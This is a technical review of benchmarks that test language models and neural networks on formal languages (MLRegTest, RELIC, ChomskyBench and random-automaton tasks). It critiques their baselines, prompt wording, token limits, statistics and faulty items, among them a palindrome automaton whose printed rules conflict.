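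Later studies used larger corpora and other kinds of similarity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares text with the public training data of the OLMo models, and *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) looks for passages with the same meaning, because n-gram matching can miss paraphrases.

Short n-grams are almost useless for measuring novelty in formal languages because the alphabets are so small. A training set of a million random binary symbols almost certainly contains every possible 16-symbol sequence, so any the model outputs would count as copied. Whole strings are a better unit, but they also need a baseline.

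The grammar can supply a baseline for how often a model should repeat training strings. If a training set consists of 1,024 random draws from L₂, about 56% of new draws will already be in it, because a few strings are so common. A model that has learned L₂ perfectly would repeat training strings at the same rate without copying. In L₁, which has about 69 billion equally likely strings, the expected rate is about 1 in 67 million, so even one repeated string would be strong evidence of memorisation.

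## Giving a pretrained language model a new language

A prompt can introduce a new language by giving examples or by stating its grammar. Suppose a tester gives a model the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb and asks for another string from the same language. The examples fit aⁿbⁿ, but they also fit the language of one or more a's followed by one or more b's, so the model has to guess which language the tester means. If the tester instead states the rules S → aSb and S → ab and asks whether they generate aaabb, the model doesn't have to guess the language, but it still has to work out whether the rules can produce that string. A model may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

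Most of the models in the experiments below came out in 2024 or 2025. Newer models may do much better, so the scores apply only to the models named.

### Inferring a three-state automaton

Gupta and colleagues used their random three-state automata to test inference from examples. In the completion task described earlier, the model sees 30 valid strings and has to extend a new prefix into a valid string. In their *transducer task*, it sees a single string of 30 symbols with a label after each one. The label is 1 if the automaton would accept the string up to that point and 0 otherwise. The model has to supply the last label. For example, if the language is the strings with an even number of a's, the model might see a0 b0 c0 a1 a0 b and should answer 0.

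For comparison, they ran some simple programs on the same problems. An *n-gram* rule takes the last n − 1 items of a sequence, finds where they occurred earlier and predicts what followed most often. In the transducer task, the 3-gram rule uses only the previous label and the current symbol. This works if the previous label identifies the automaton's state, but two of the three states always share a label. Longer n-grams do better because the symbols further back help identify which of the two it is in. A brute-force program checks every three-state automaton against the examples and predicts the answer by a vote among those that fit.

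The table shows accuracy in percent. For each language model, it gives the better result from the standard prompts, which do not mention automata.

| Method or model | Completion | Transducer |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 3-gram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Common ending, prefix ignored | 84.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 82.8 | 86.9 |
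| o3-mini (January 2025) | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (2024) | 79.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 74.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random ending or constant label | 53.3 | 68.9 |

On the completion task, the rule that ignores the prefix scored higher than all 24 language models with a valid result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be no worse than this rule, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.5% to 87.5%. The 4-gram rule, however, beat every model by a statistically significant margin on both tasks. On the transducer task, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored higher than every other language model, including GPT-5.

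Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on the divisible-by-3 automaton mentioned earlier, where a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, suggest that it was using something like a 3-gram rule. In five ninths of cases, the previous label and the current symbol determine the answer. An a adds nothing, so the label stays the same, and a b or c after a label of 1 always leads to 0. Claude got 93.5% of these cases right. In the other cases, the answer depends on whether the sum so far leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and Claude got only 43.8% right, which is worse than guessing. The 6-gram rule got 60.7% of those cases right.

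### Telling the model what kind of rule to look for

Gupta and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "unable to perform well at language inference", but their own results with other prompts complicate this conclusion. In one of these prompts, they told the model that a three-state DFA produced the data, and in another they used the house description mentioned earlier.

| Model and task | Standard prompts | DFA named | House with three rooms |
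|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, transducer | 83.6 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| o3-mini, transducer | 74.7 | 86.1 | 92.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, transducer | 86.9 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5, completion | 77.9 | 66.0 | 87.5 |
| o3-mini, completion | 81.1 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completion | 82.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |

On the transducer task, GPT-5 did as well as the brute-force search once the prompt described the structure, even though the automata were just as random and unfamiliar as before. Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-5 scored 83.6% with or without that request when the prompt left out the structure. Adding that the sequence came from "an unknown but consistent grammar" raised the score only to 85.2%. The gain came from specifying that the rule was a very small automaton, which is built into the brute-force program.

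The lower score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 could not infer a new language from examples. It shows that GPT-5 did not find the right kind of rule when the prompt asked only for the next element of a sequence. The n-gram rules had an advantage here because recent symbols and labels often reveal the state of a small automaton. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the task's difficulty can't explain the reasoning models' low scores on the standard prompts. Their broader claim that language models cannot generalise to entirely new language tasks doesn't fit GPT-5's 97%.

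In the completion task, by contrast, the standard prompt already says that the strings follow a simple grammar, and naming the DFA made GPT-5 and o3-mini worse. A valid ten-symbol string shows only that the automaton accepts at the end, not whether it accepts after each earlier symbol, so a model can't easily reconstruct the automaton one step at a time. A model that tries and gets it wrong may do worse than one that copies a common ending. GPT-5 did best with the house description, but its 87.5% was still below the 4-gram rule. It therefore had real trouble with this task, but its scores on two descriptions of the same problem differed by more than 20 points, so no single score measures its ability.

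When Gupta and colleagues increased the number of examples from 30 to 600, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo model became more accurate on both tasks. It eventually did about as well as the 6-gram rule on the transducer task, but it stayed below the 4-gram rule on the completion task at every number of examples.

### Applying a context-free grammar

In RELIC, the prompt states the whole grammar, so the model only has to decide whether that grammar generates a given string. How much work this takes depends on the number of rules and the length of the string. A standard parsing algorithm first finds the nonterminals that can produce each single symbol. It then takes longer and longer substrings, splits each one in two in every possible way, and looks for a rule that joins the parts. A string of ℓ symbols has (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6 combinations of substring and split, which is 165 for 10 symbols and 20,825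 for 50.

Petty and colleagues predicted that, for a grammar with G rules and a string of ℓ symbols, the number of reasoning steps a transformer needs should grow at least as fast as G × ℓ^1.7 and no faster than G × ℓ⁶. Lengthening the string from 10 to 50 symbols should multiply the steps by at least 15. These are worst-case figures, and some strings are much easier. For example, a model can reject a string immediately if the grammar generates no strings that start with its first symbol.

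They ran the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025. The table gives average accuracy on valid and invalid strings, weighted equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 |

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy fell fastest at a string length of between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. The number of nonlexical rules, which replace one nonterminal with two, mattered more than the other measures of grammar size. In a regression, a tenfold increase in the number of these rules was associated with a drop of about 24 points in o3's accuracy. As the number of rules approached 500, all eight models were at or below chance.

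Several models leaned heavily towards one answer. GPT-4.1 nano and mini called nearly all 50-symbol strings valid, while GPT-4.1 called most strings of any length invalid. This bias makes plain accuracy misleading. In the regression, accuracy rose with string length for five of the eight models, even though it fell for all of them when valid and invalid strings had equal weight. This is probably because long strings in RELIC are more often invalid, so a model that tends to answer "no" seems to improve as the strings get longer.

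### From derivation to guessing

The number of tokens the OpenAI models wrote peaked on fairly short strings, at about a tenth of the models' token limits, and then fell as the strings got longer instead of growing as predicted. To find out what had changed, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. A response counted as rule-based if it gave a full derivation or a rigorous argument that none exists, and as heuristic if it relied on clues such as the string's length. The share of rule-based responses also peaked on short strings, then fell quickly at about the same lengths where the models began to write less.

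In one response, the distilled DeepSeek model guessed correctly that a string was invalid, but for the wrong reason. It rejected the string because it did not contain the symbol t27, which appeared nowhere in the grammar.

Petty and colleagues call this shift "quiet quitting" and infer that it also happened in o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI hides. The evidence for these two models is indirect. They also wrote less on long strings as their accuracy fell, but a model can write less because it quickly found a sound reason to reject the string. Counting tokens only on valid strings would be a better test, because accepting a valid string has no such shortcut. Deriving a 50-symbol string takes exactly 99 rule applications, 49 nonlexical and 50 lexical. The evidence for the GPT-4.1 models is more direct, but it relies on GPT-5's classifications, which matched the majority human judgment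 on only 83% of a sample of 62 responses.

The fine-tuning experiment described earlier tested whether the two Gemma models scored near 50% because they didn't understand what the prompt was asking. Five passes through training examples in the same format should have fixed that, but accuracy did not change significantly, so misunderstanding the format is unlikely to be the main reason these two small models failed. The larger models evidently understood the question, since they solved short examples by correct derivations.

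### Scores across the Chomsky hierarchy

ChomskyBench, a suite of 115 tasks by Dong and colleagues, gives the model the rules of a language or machine and several questions about it, such as how many steps the machine takes and whether it accepts. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The suite divides the context-free level in two. A pushdown automaton can recognize a *deterministic* language without ever having to choose between moves. For a *nondeterministic* language, it has to guess. To recognize palindromes, for example, it has to guess where the middle of the string is.

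The table gives accuracy in percent for seven models from 2025, with the average for all twelve models in the last row.

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
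| Kimi K2 | 29.2 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 10.7 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Average of all twelve | 22 | 13 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

Dong and colleagues report a "sharp, monotonic decrease" up the hierarchy for all models, but only Qwen3-235B shows one. GPT-5 did worst by far on deterministic context-free tasks and improved at every level after that. Dong and colleagues use o3 as their example of the trend, but they start from its 28.6% on nondeterministic tasks and leave out its 20.7% on deterministic ones. The averages fall overall, from their highest on regular tasks to their lowest on the top two levels, but they rise at two of the four steps between levels.

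The supposed "cliff" between context-free and context-sensitive languages also varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped sharply from nondeterministic to context-sensitive tasks, while o3 dropped by less than 4 points and GPT-5 improved. GPT-4o got one answer right at each level, and its score fell from 4.8% to 3.6% only because there were more context-sensitive tasks.

There are too few tasks to tell whether scores decline steadily. GPT-5's 6.9% is 2 correct answers out of 29, and its 21.7% at the top level is 5 out of 23, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The percentages also don't match the stated numbers of tasks at the top three levels, which are 15, 27 and 20. A score of 19.0% is impossible with 15 tasks but equals 4 out of 21, and the scores at the other two levels imply 28 and 23 tasks. These implied counts bring the total to 125 tasks, yet the published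 overall averages equal total correct answers divided by 115. Dividing by 125 would lower o3's average from 27.8% to 25.6%.

DeepSeek V3.1's results are the clearest evidence that a task's level does not determine its difficulty. When Dong and colleagues also gave the model 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt was right, it solved 65% of the nondeterministic context-free tasks but only 14% of the regular ones. Something about these regular tasks, such as their format or the number of steps to trace, must have been harder for this model than the extra memory that the context-free tasks require.

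### Writing programs in an unfamiliar syntax

Applying a grammar can also mean writing strings that obey it. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, gave models the grammar of a small programming language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. The main experiment replaced keywords such as "loop" with meaningless tokens such as `v_xkqm`, so the models could learn the rules only from the grammar. The models had three tasks, each with 200 items: judging whether a program is valid, writing a program that brings the robot to a given final state, and translating step-by-step English instructions into code.

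For the translation task, the table gives three increasingly strict measures: whether the code parses, whether it has the right effect when run, and whether its structure exactly matches the reference program. All the models are from 2025, and scores are percentages.

| Model | Judging validity | Reaching the goal | Translation: parses | Translation: right effect | Translation: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
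| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The high scores for reaching the goal don't show that models can handle deep nesting. In the published example, the robot has to end up 46 squares away and facing west, which takes only one command to move and one to turn, with no loops or conditions. The translation task is a better test because its instructions require up to ten levels of nesting.

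The strictest translation measure has the opposite problem, because it also penalises harmless changes. Models often replaced an expression such as 4 × 3 with its value, 12. The instructions required an exact match in structure, so this counts as an error, even though the model may have followed the grammar correctly. These replacements may explain much of the gap between GPT-5-mini's scores of 60.5% for the right effect and 6.0% for the same structure.

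Li and colleagues tested the effect of nesting on a single model, MiMo-V2-Flash. When they raised the maximum depth from 2 to 20, the share of translations that parsed fell from 42% to 10%, and the share with the right structure fell from 39% to 0.5%. Their generator also tends to produce longer programs when it allows more depth, so length may explain part of the decline. Written reasoning helped a lot at depth 2, where only 9.5% of translations parsed without it. At depth 10, adding up to five worked examples to the prompt did not help.

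Li and colleagues also claim that models rely on familiar keywords to guess what the code means, but their evidence is thin. With ordinary keywords, 24.5% of MiMo-V2-Flash's translations parsed, compared with 21.5% with meaningless ones. That is 49 of 200 programs against 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not repeat the comparison with the other models.

### Following the rules of an invented language

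*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, published in September 2026, uses similar tasks to argue that language models are capable of real abstraction and that surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow which, can't explain everything a model writes. The researchers described invented languages in English, without examples, and chose rules that conflict with such patterns. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each.

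One experiment used a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story without including the list. The second included the list but also asked for an English story. The third presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the output.

| Model | No list, English story | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
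|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

The large difference between the last two columns is good evidence that the instruction determined how these three models used the list, because the columns would be similar if the models merely repeated the contents of their prompts. The Llama base model hardly used the pairs, and its last two conditions did not differ significantly.

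This result is weaker evidence for abstraction. A model could get a high score by repeating a few of the listed pairs, and the measure doesn't check whether the output has any grammar. A translation task gives stronger evidence because it has an answer key. Some models produced exact matches even in its hardest version, where the right answer shares no characters with the prompt. Another task required two verbs where English has one, and all the models produced both at least some of the time.

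The paper's conclusion is compatible with low benchmark scores. It argues only that the ability exists, and a few correct translations that surface patterns can't explain are enough to show that. RELIC and ChomskyBench measure how often models get the answer right, and a model that can follow a new rule may still fail on most long problems.

### Symbols, wording and missing answers

How a prompt formats its strings can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Tokenizers often merge several letters into one token, so abcab may reach the model as "abc" and "ab". Gupta and colleagues added commas to prevent this, but the commas lowered the completion score of every model with results for both versions. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 79.5% to 60.7%, and several others scored within a few points of the 53.3% scored by random endings.

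In a separate check, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 each classified all 100 test strings correctly when the prompt gave them a short regular expression, so the models could read the strings. But the transducer prompts always use commas, so the two tasks differ in tokenization as well as in the information they provide. To measure the benefit of labels, a tester should write the strings the same way in both tasks.

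Asking for step-by-step reasoning can also lower a score. On the transducer task, it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.7% to 67.8%, slightly below the score from always giving the same label. Gupta and colleagues tried two prompts on some proprietary models and reported the better score, but used only one prompt on the open-weight models. This gives those proprietary models a small advantage, since the better of two noisy scores is too high on average. To avoid this, a tester can choose the prompt on one set of languages and report the score on another.

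Unusable answers partly determined which prompt each model's published score came from. When the completion prompt asked for an immediate answer, 99.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses and 80% of o3-mini's were unusable, so their published scores come from the step-by-step prompt. Even a small share of unusable answers can change the ranking of models with similar scores. GPT-4o dropped eight places when Gupta and colleagues counted unusable answers as wrong, although only 1.9% of its responses to the better prompt were unusable.

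### Token limits and tools

A low score can also reflect a limit on how much the model may write. In RELIC, Petty and colleagues set no limit for the OpenAI models, but capped the Gemma models at 4,096 tokens and the distilled DeepSeek model at 2,048. At one token per split, a full parsing table for a 50-symbol string would need more than 20,000 tokens. These smaller models could not write out the standard algorithm for long strings within their limits, so their scores on those strings are little evidence of whether they could have carried it out with more tokens. Reporting the share of responses that hit the limit would help to separate the effect of the cap from a lack of ability.

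Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. On ChomskyBench, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks with a single attempt and 17.4% when its most common answer across 32 attempts was scored. It solved 39.1% when a checker picked out any correct answer among the 32. The last figure measures the model and the checker together, because the model can't pick out the correct answer on its own.

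Access to tools changes the results even more. Dong and colleagues report that ordinary programs solved each of their tasks in under a millisecond without errors, while the language models averaged between about 10 seconds and 6 minutes. A model that can run code may write such a program itself. A parser for any RELIC grammar takes a few dozen lines, and a search through all three-state automata is not much longer. The benchmark then measures whether the model can write a textbook program, and longer strings hardly make the task harder.

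Even with an interpreter, a model doing the standard transducer task would still have to think of searching through small automata. Giving GPT-5 this information raised its score to 97%. Comparing runs with and without code, and with and without the structure in the prompt, would show whether a model lacks the right idea or makes mistakes in carrying it out.

Some tools don't require the model to write any code. With *grammar-constrained decoding*, software checks each token as the model writes and blocks those the grammar does not allow. Finished programs then always parse, so the share that parse no longer measures the model's grasp of the grammar. The other measures used by Li and colleagues are still informative, because a valid program can send the robot to the wrong square.

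## Assembling and checking a benchmark suite

A result on one language may depend on a quirk of that language, so testers combine many languages into a suite. They choose the languages, decide which sources of difficulty to vary, generate the strings and verify the answers. Then they run simple baselines, try the suite on a small scale, release it and eventually renew it. The table compares four suites from earlier sections.

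| Suite | Contents | How the designers chose them | What determines the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 18 languages | By hand, across the Chomsky hierarchy | A membership test for each language |
| *MLRegTest* | 1,800 regular languages | Ten patterns per class, varied systematically | A DFA |
| RELIC-500 | 200 context-free grammars | At random, then filtered | A parser |
| ChomskyBench | 115 tasks | By hand | A verifier program for each task |

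### Covering a range of languages

FLaRe, a benchmark by Butoi and colleagues, is easy to extend because adding a language takes only two programs, one that samples valid strings and one that tests membership. But any two of its 18 languages usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which property makes a language difficult.

*MLRegTest* sorts its languages into 16 classes by which symbols a rule relates to each other and how the rule combines its conditions. A local rule concerns neighbouring symbols. A piecewise rule concerns symbols that occur in a certain order at any distance. A tier-based rule ignores all symbols outside a chosen set and treats the remaining ones as neighbours. The table shows accuracy for seven of the classes, averaged over four architectures, three training set sizes and four test sets.

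| Class | Example of a rule | Languages | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | No aa | 90 | 86.2% |
| Complement of strictly local | At least one aa | 90 | 85.5% |
| Locally testable | If aa occurs, ab must occur too | 90 | 85.5% |
| Locally threshold testable | At least two occurrences of aa | 180 | 84.2% |
| Tier-based strictly local | No aa once all symbols except a and e are gone | 150 | 83.9% |
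| Strictly piecewise | No a with another a anywhere after it | 90 | 81.6% |
| Counting modulo a prime | Even number of a's | 30 | 77.0% |

The size of the automaton is a poor guide to difficulty. The language of strings with an even number of a's needs a DFA with only two states, yet it belongs to the hardest class. Across the whole suite, the correlation between accuracy and number of states was only −0.10.

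A complicated rule can define a simple language, so the designers checked the class assigned to each language. For each class, an algorithm can decide whether an automaton's language belongs to it. A language counts as an example of its class only if it belongs to none of the smaller or unrelated classes in the suite.

Even so, each class has only ten basic patterns, and its other languages are variations on them. The star-free class (all languages that first-order logic can define using the order of symbols) had the highest accuracy, 88.4%, although it includes most of the harder classes in the table. The designers suspect that their 30 examples of this class happen to be unusually easy.

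They also advise against drawing automata at random, because on average 88% of the ones they drew were strictly local. This warning depends on their generator, which included each possible transition with probability one half. With seven states, a symbol then leads from each state to 3.5 states on average. After a few symbols the automaton could be in almost any state, and it accepts if any of these is an accepting state, so it accepts nearly every string. The language of all strings is strictly local because it forbids nothing. Gupta and colleagues drew automata in which each symbol leads from each state to exactly one state, so the 88% figure doesn't apply to theirs. A tester who draws languages at random can run the same classification algorithms on them.

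### Varying one factor at a time

*MLRegTest* includes every class with alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 symbols. Most classes also have three versions, whose rules involve sequences of up to two, four or six symbols. *MLRegTest* trains all four architectures on every language with all three training set sizes, so class, alphabet, architecture and amount of data vary independently.

Changing one setting of a benchmark can still change another property, such as how well a shortcut scores. For example, a shortcut for the language of strings without aa is to accept only strings that contain no a. It rejects every invalid string, since each contains aa. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, it also accepts most valid strings, because most of them contain no a.

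| Alphabet | Shortcut on random strings of 20 to 29 symbols | Shortcut on pairs one edit apart | Networks' mean accuracy, all languages and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 81.2% |
| 16 | 61% | 50% | 84.2% |
| 64 | 84% | 50% | 85.6% |

The shortcut is useless on the close pairs, because one edit can add at most one a, so the valid string in each pair must already contain an a. The networks' higher accuracy with larger alphabets may therefore come partly from such shortcuts. Running a few such rules on every language before training any networks would show where the random test is too easy.

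Trimming a random grammar changes its size unpredictably, so Petty and colleagues could not set up a regular grid for RELIC-500 and filtered their random grammars instead. After filtering, symbols and lexical rules still had the correlation of 0.54 mentioned earlier, nonterminals and nonlexical rules had one of 0.31, and the other four correlations were at most 0.07. In a regression with two factors, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.54 therefore makes the standard errors 19% larger, and one of 0.31 makes them only 5% larger, so the filtering separated the factors well enough.

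String length was harder to control. A grammar that reaches 90% of its target of 1,000 strings may have all 500 invalid strings but only 400 of the 500 valid ones. Some grammars can't generate enough long strings, and for others the sampler may produce them too rarely because it applies rules at random without first fixing the length. The valid strings at length 50 therefore come from a different mix of grammars than those at length 5. To measure the effect of length alone, a tester can limit the comparison to grammars that have enough strings at every length.

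### Training and test sets

For each language, *MLRegTest* has 100,000 training strings, 100,000 development strings for monitoring the training, and four test sets of 100,000 strings each: short random strings, long random strings, short close pairs, and long close pairs. Half of the strings in every set are valid. Each set also has subsets of 10,000 and 1,000 strings, with the smaller contained in the larger.

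Because each larger training set includes the smaller ones, accuracy should rise with the number of training strings. It rose from 76.9% with 1,000 strings to 85.4% with 10,000 and 88.7% with 100,000. If accuracy had not risen, the designers would have had reason to suspect a fault in the data or the training code.

Training on strings of 20 to 29 symbols for every language keeps the languages comparable, but it may make some harder to learn. The simple RNNs did badly at counting modulo a number, which Delétang and colleagues' RNNs had learned from training sets that included very short strings. The designers suggest that the lack of short strings may be one reason.

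### A palindrome machine with two answers

About 15% of the tasks in ChomskyBench come from textbooks, and the designers wrote the rest. Dong and colleagues report that five researchers spent about 860 hours on the suite. One group wrote the tasks and the programs that generate test cases, while another independently wrote the verifiers. A task entered the suite only if the two agreed, which the paper describes as ensuring "100% mathematical validity".

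The paper's example task does not meet that standard. It describes a linear bounded automaton that should recognise even-length palindromes over a and b. The machine replaces the first letter with a mark (X for a, Y for b), looks for the same letter at the other end, replaces that with Z or W, and returns to the next unmarked letter. The model has to run it on abba and report the number of steps, the final state, the number of X and Y marks, and the number of Z and W marks.

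The printed rules contain two different moves for state q1 and symbol a. In one, the machine keeps the a and goes right. In the other, it changes the a to Z, switches to state q3 and goes left. State q2 has the same conflict for symbol b. The comments beside the rules suggest that the machine should go right until it reaches the end marker $ and change the letter only on the way back. But the state is still q1 on the way back, so the rules don't distinguish the two cases.

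The table shows what happens on abba if the machine starts on the first letter.

| At the final a | At the second b | Moves before no rule applies | X and Y marks | Z and W marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks it on the way back | Goes right | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Marks it on the way back | Marks it | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Marks it on first reaching it | Goes right | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Marks it on first reaching it | Marks it | 10 | 2 | 2 |

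None of these runs accepts the palindrome, because no rule covers reading Z or W. The machine could also move back and forth forever between the final a and the end marker. The prompt also doesn't specify where the machine starts. If it starts on the left end marker, the rule for empty input applies and the machine accepts immediately.

The printed part of the verifier shows how the designers could have missed this. Its function for choosing a move takes the state, the symbol, the position, the tape and a history of directions, and according to a comment, context will determine which move applies. In a linear bounded automaton, only the state and symbol determine the available moves, so the verifier runs a different machine from the one in the prompt.

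Two teams can easily agree on an answer even when a machine's printed rules differ from what its designers intended. Both know how a palindrome checker should work, so one team calculates the answer for the intended machine and the other writes code for it. Their answers match, although neither has followed the printed rules. The benchmark may then mark a model wrong for following those rules and right for guessing the designers' intention from the comments.

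The machine is easy to repair by adding separate states for the way back, rules for turning around at Z and W, and a rule for accepting when q0 reads either mark. With these changes, it accepts abba after 15 moves, with two marks of each kind. A program can catch such errors by reading the rules from the finished prompt, rejecting any pair of state and symbol with more than one move, and running the machine. Better still, the designers can produce the prompt and the verifier from the same table of rules.

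This one example affects how to read the paper's error analysis, though it doesn't show how many of the 115 tasks have similar faults. In that analysis, a language model graded the wrong answers and gave lower marks for applying transition rules than for understanding the terminology. Dong and colleagues conclude that models understand the tasks but fail to carry them out. But where the rules conflict, a model can fail because the task is impossible to carry out.

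### Checking that each item has an answer

A recognition item in RELIC has a definite answer, because the prompt contains the whole grammar and a parser can decide every case. Tasks that give only examples need a different check, such as the brute-force search by Gupta and colleagues, which solved essentially every completion problem but only 96.4% of the transducer problems. In a transducer problem, if the automaton has never read the last symbol in its current state before, the examples may fit some automata that accept and others that reject. No model can be expected to score much above 96.4% on the transducer task.

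This search used the fact that the automaton has three states, which the standard prompts leave out, so it doesn't prove that the problems are solvable from those prompts. The 6-gram rule is better evidence because it doesn't use the number of states and still got more than 90% right on both tasks.

For networks that train from scratch, the training set has to contain enough information to learn the rule. *MLRegTest* cites a proof that, for most of its classes, a simple algorithm can identify the language from a fairly small number of valid strings. The proof assumes that the algorithm is given the class and settings such as the length of the longest sequence a rule can refer to. A network isn't given this information, so it may fail only because it has too many possible rules to choose from.

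Outside formal languages, faulty items are common enough to distort benchmark results. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had language models write test questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks removed about 11% of the 16,669 questions for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key. Among the six models that wrote questions in every subject, the share removed ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%. Two people also rated about 150 questions for ambiguity, correctness and solvability. Programs can do most of these checks for a grammar suite, but the palindrome machine shows why somebody should also solve a sample of items using only the prompt.

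### Trying the suite out

Before its main experiment, *MLRegTest* tested 192 combinations of training settings for each architecture on 32 languages, two from each class. This took 24,576 training runs, more than the 21,600 in the main experiment. *MLRegTest* selected the settings using development data, so the test sets did not influence the choice.

A pilot can still favour one architecture. The pilot tried only two learning rates, 0.01 and 0.0001. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) did best with the higher one and the other three architectures with the lower one. In the main experiment the GRU averaged 90.6%, compared with 82.6% for the transformer, 82.5% for the LSTM and 79.0% for the simple RNN. The GRU had far fewer parameters than the transformer or the LSTM, so size can't explain its lead. But the other three might have done better with a learning rate between the two.

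A pilot also helps to decide how many languages to test. GPT-5's completion score came from only 30 automata, with 30 problems for each, and had a margin of error of 6.2 points. A margin this wide implies that GPT-5's accuracy varied a lot between automata, so even unlimited problems on the same 30 would only reduce the margin to about 5.7 points. Spreading the same 900 problems over 300 automata, with three for each, would reduce it to about 3 points.

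### Repeated runs and fair averages

*MLRegTest* uses a single training run for each combination of language, architecture and training set size. Some of its classes come in pairs with exactly the same strings and opposite labels. The averages in these pairs should be equal, but chance makes them differ by 0.3 to 0.7 points, so a gap of that size between two other classes is weak evidence of a real difference. Chance matters far more for a single language. On the language of strings with an even number of a's, with 16 symbols and 1,000 training strings, the GRU scored 99.96% on the long close pairs, the transformer scored 81%, and the other two architectures did no better than guessing, but it would take more seeds to tell how typical those runs were.

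Confidence intervals are also important for pretrained models. On RELIC-500, Petty and colleagues report an accuracy of 53.9% for GPT-4.1, with a standard error of 4.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 63%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The same grammars were hard for most of their models, so comparing two models grammar by grammar can reveal a difference that doesn't show in their separate intervals.

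An average over the suite depends on how much weight each language gets. In the averages that *MLRegTest* reports for different kinds of logic, classes with more languages count for more, so one class with 300 languages dominates the first-order logic group.

| Group of classes | Each language counts equally | Each class counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| First-order logic | 83.7% | 85.2% |

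The gap between the groups nearly disappears when each class counts equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but a conclusion that holds under only one of them is weak. The designers released the accuracy of every run, so other researchers can calculate their own averages. Any suite should at least report each language or grammar separately, because an average of 90% over ten languages could mean 90% on each, or 100% on nine and 0% on the tenth.

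### Whether the scores predict anything else

Testers often want a score to indicate more than skill with artificial strings. Petty and colleagues compared RELIC with two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and two of instruction following, IFEval and IFEvalCode. For RELIC, they measured the length of the longest strings that a model could reliably classify better than its minimum accuracy. This length broadly correlated with scores on all four benchmarks. They take this as evidence that RELIC measures more than whether a model understands an unusual prompt.

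The comparison covers at most the eight models in their study. With eight independent models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.96. But these models aren't independent, since five come from OpenAI and two from the Gemma 3 family.

A correlation can also be high just because the models fall into two clusters. Three of the eight are small models that scored close to 50% on RELIC. Suppose the averages of the small and large groups differ by four within-group standard deviations on both tests, and the two scores are unrelated within each group. The overall correlation would still be about 0.79, because large models beat small ones on both tests. The same is true of almost any pair of tests, including tests of how well a model copes with unusual prompts.

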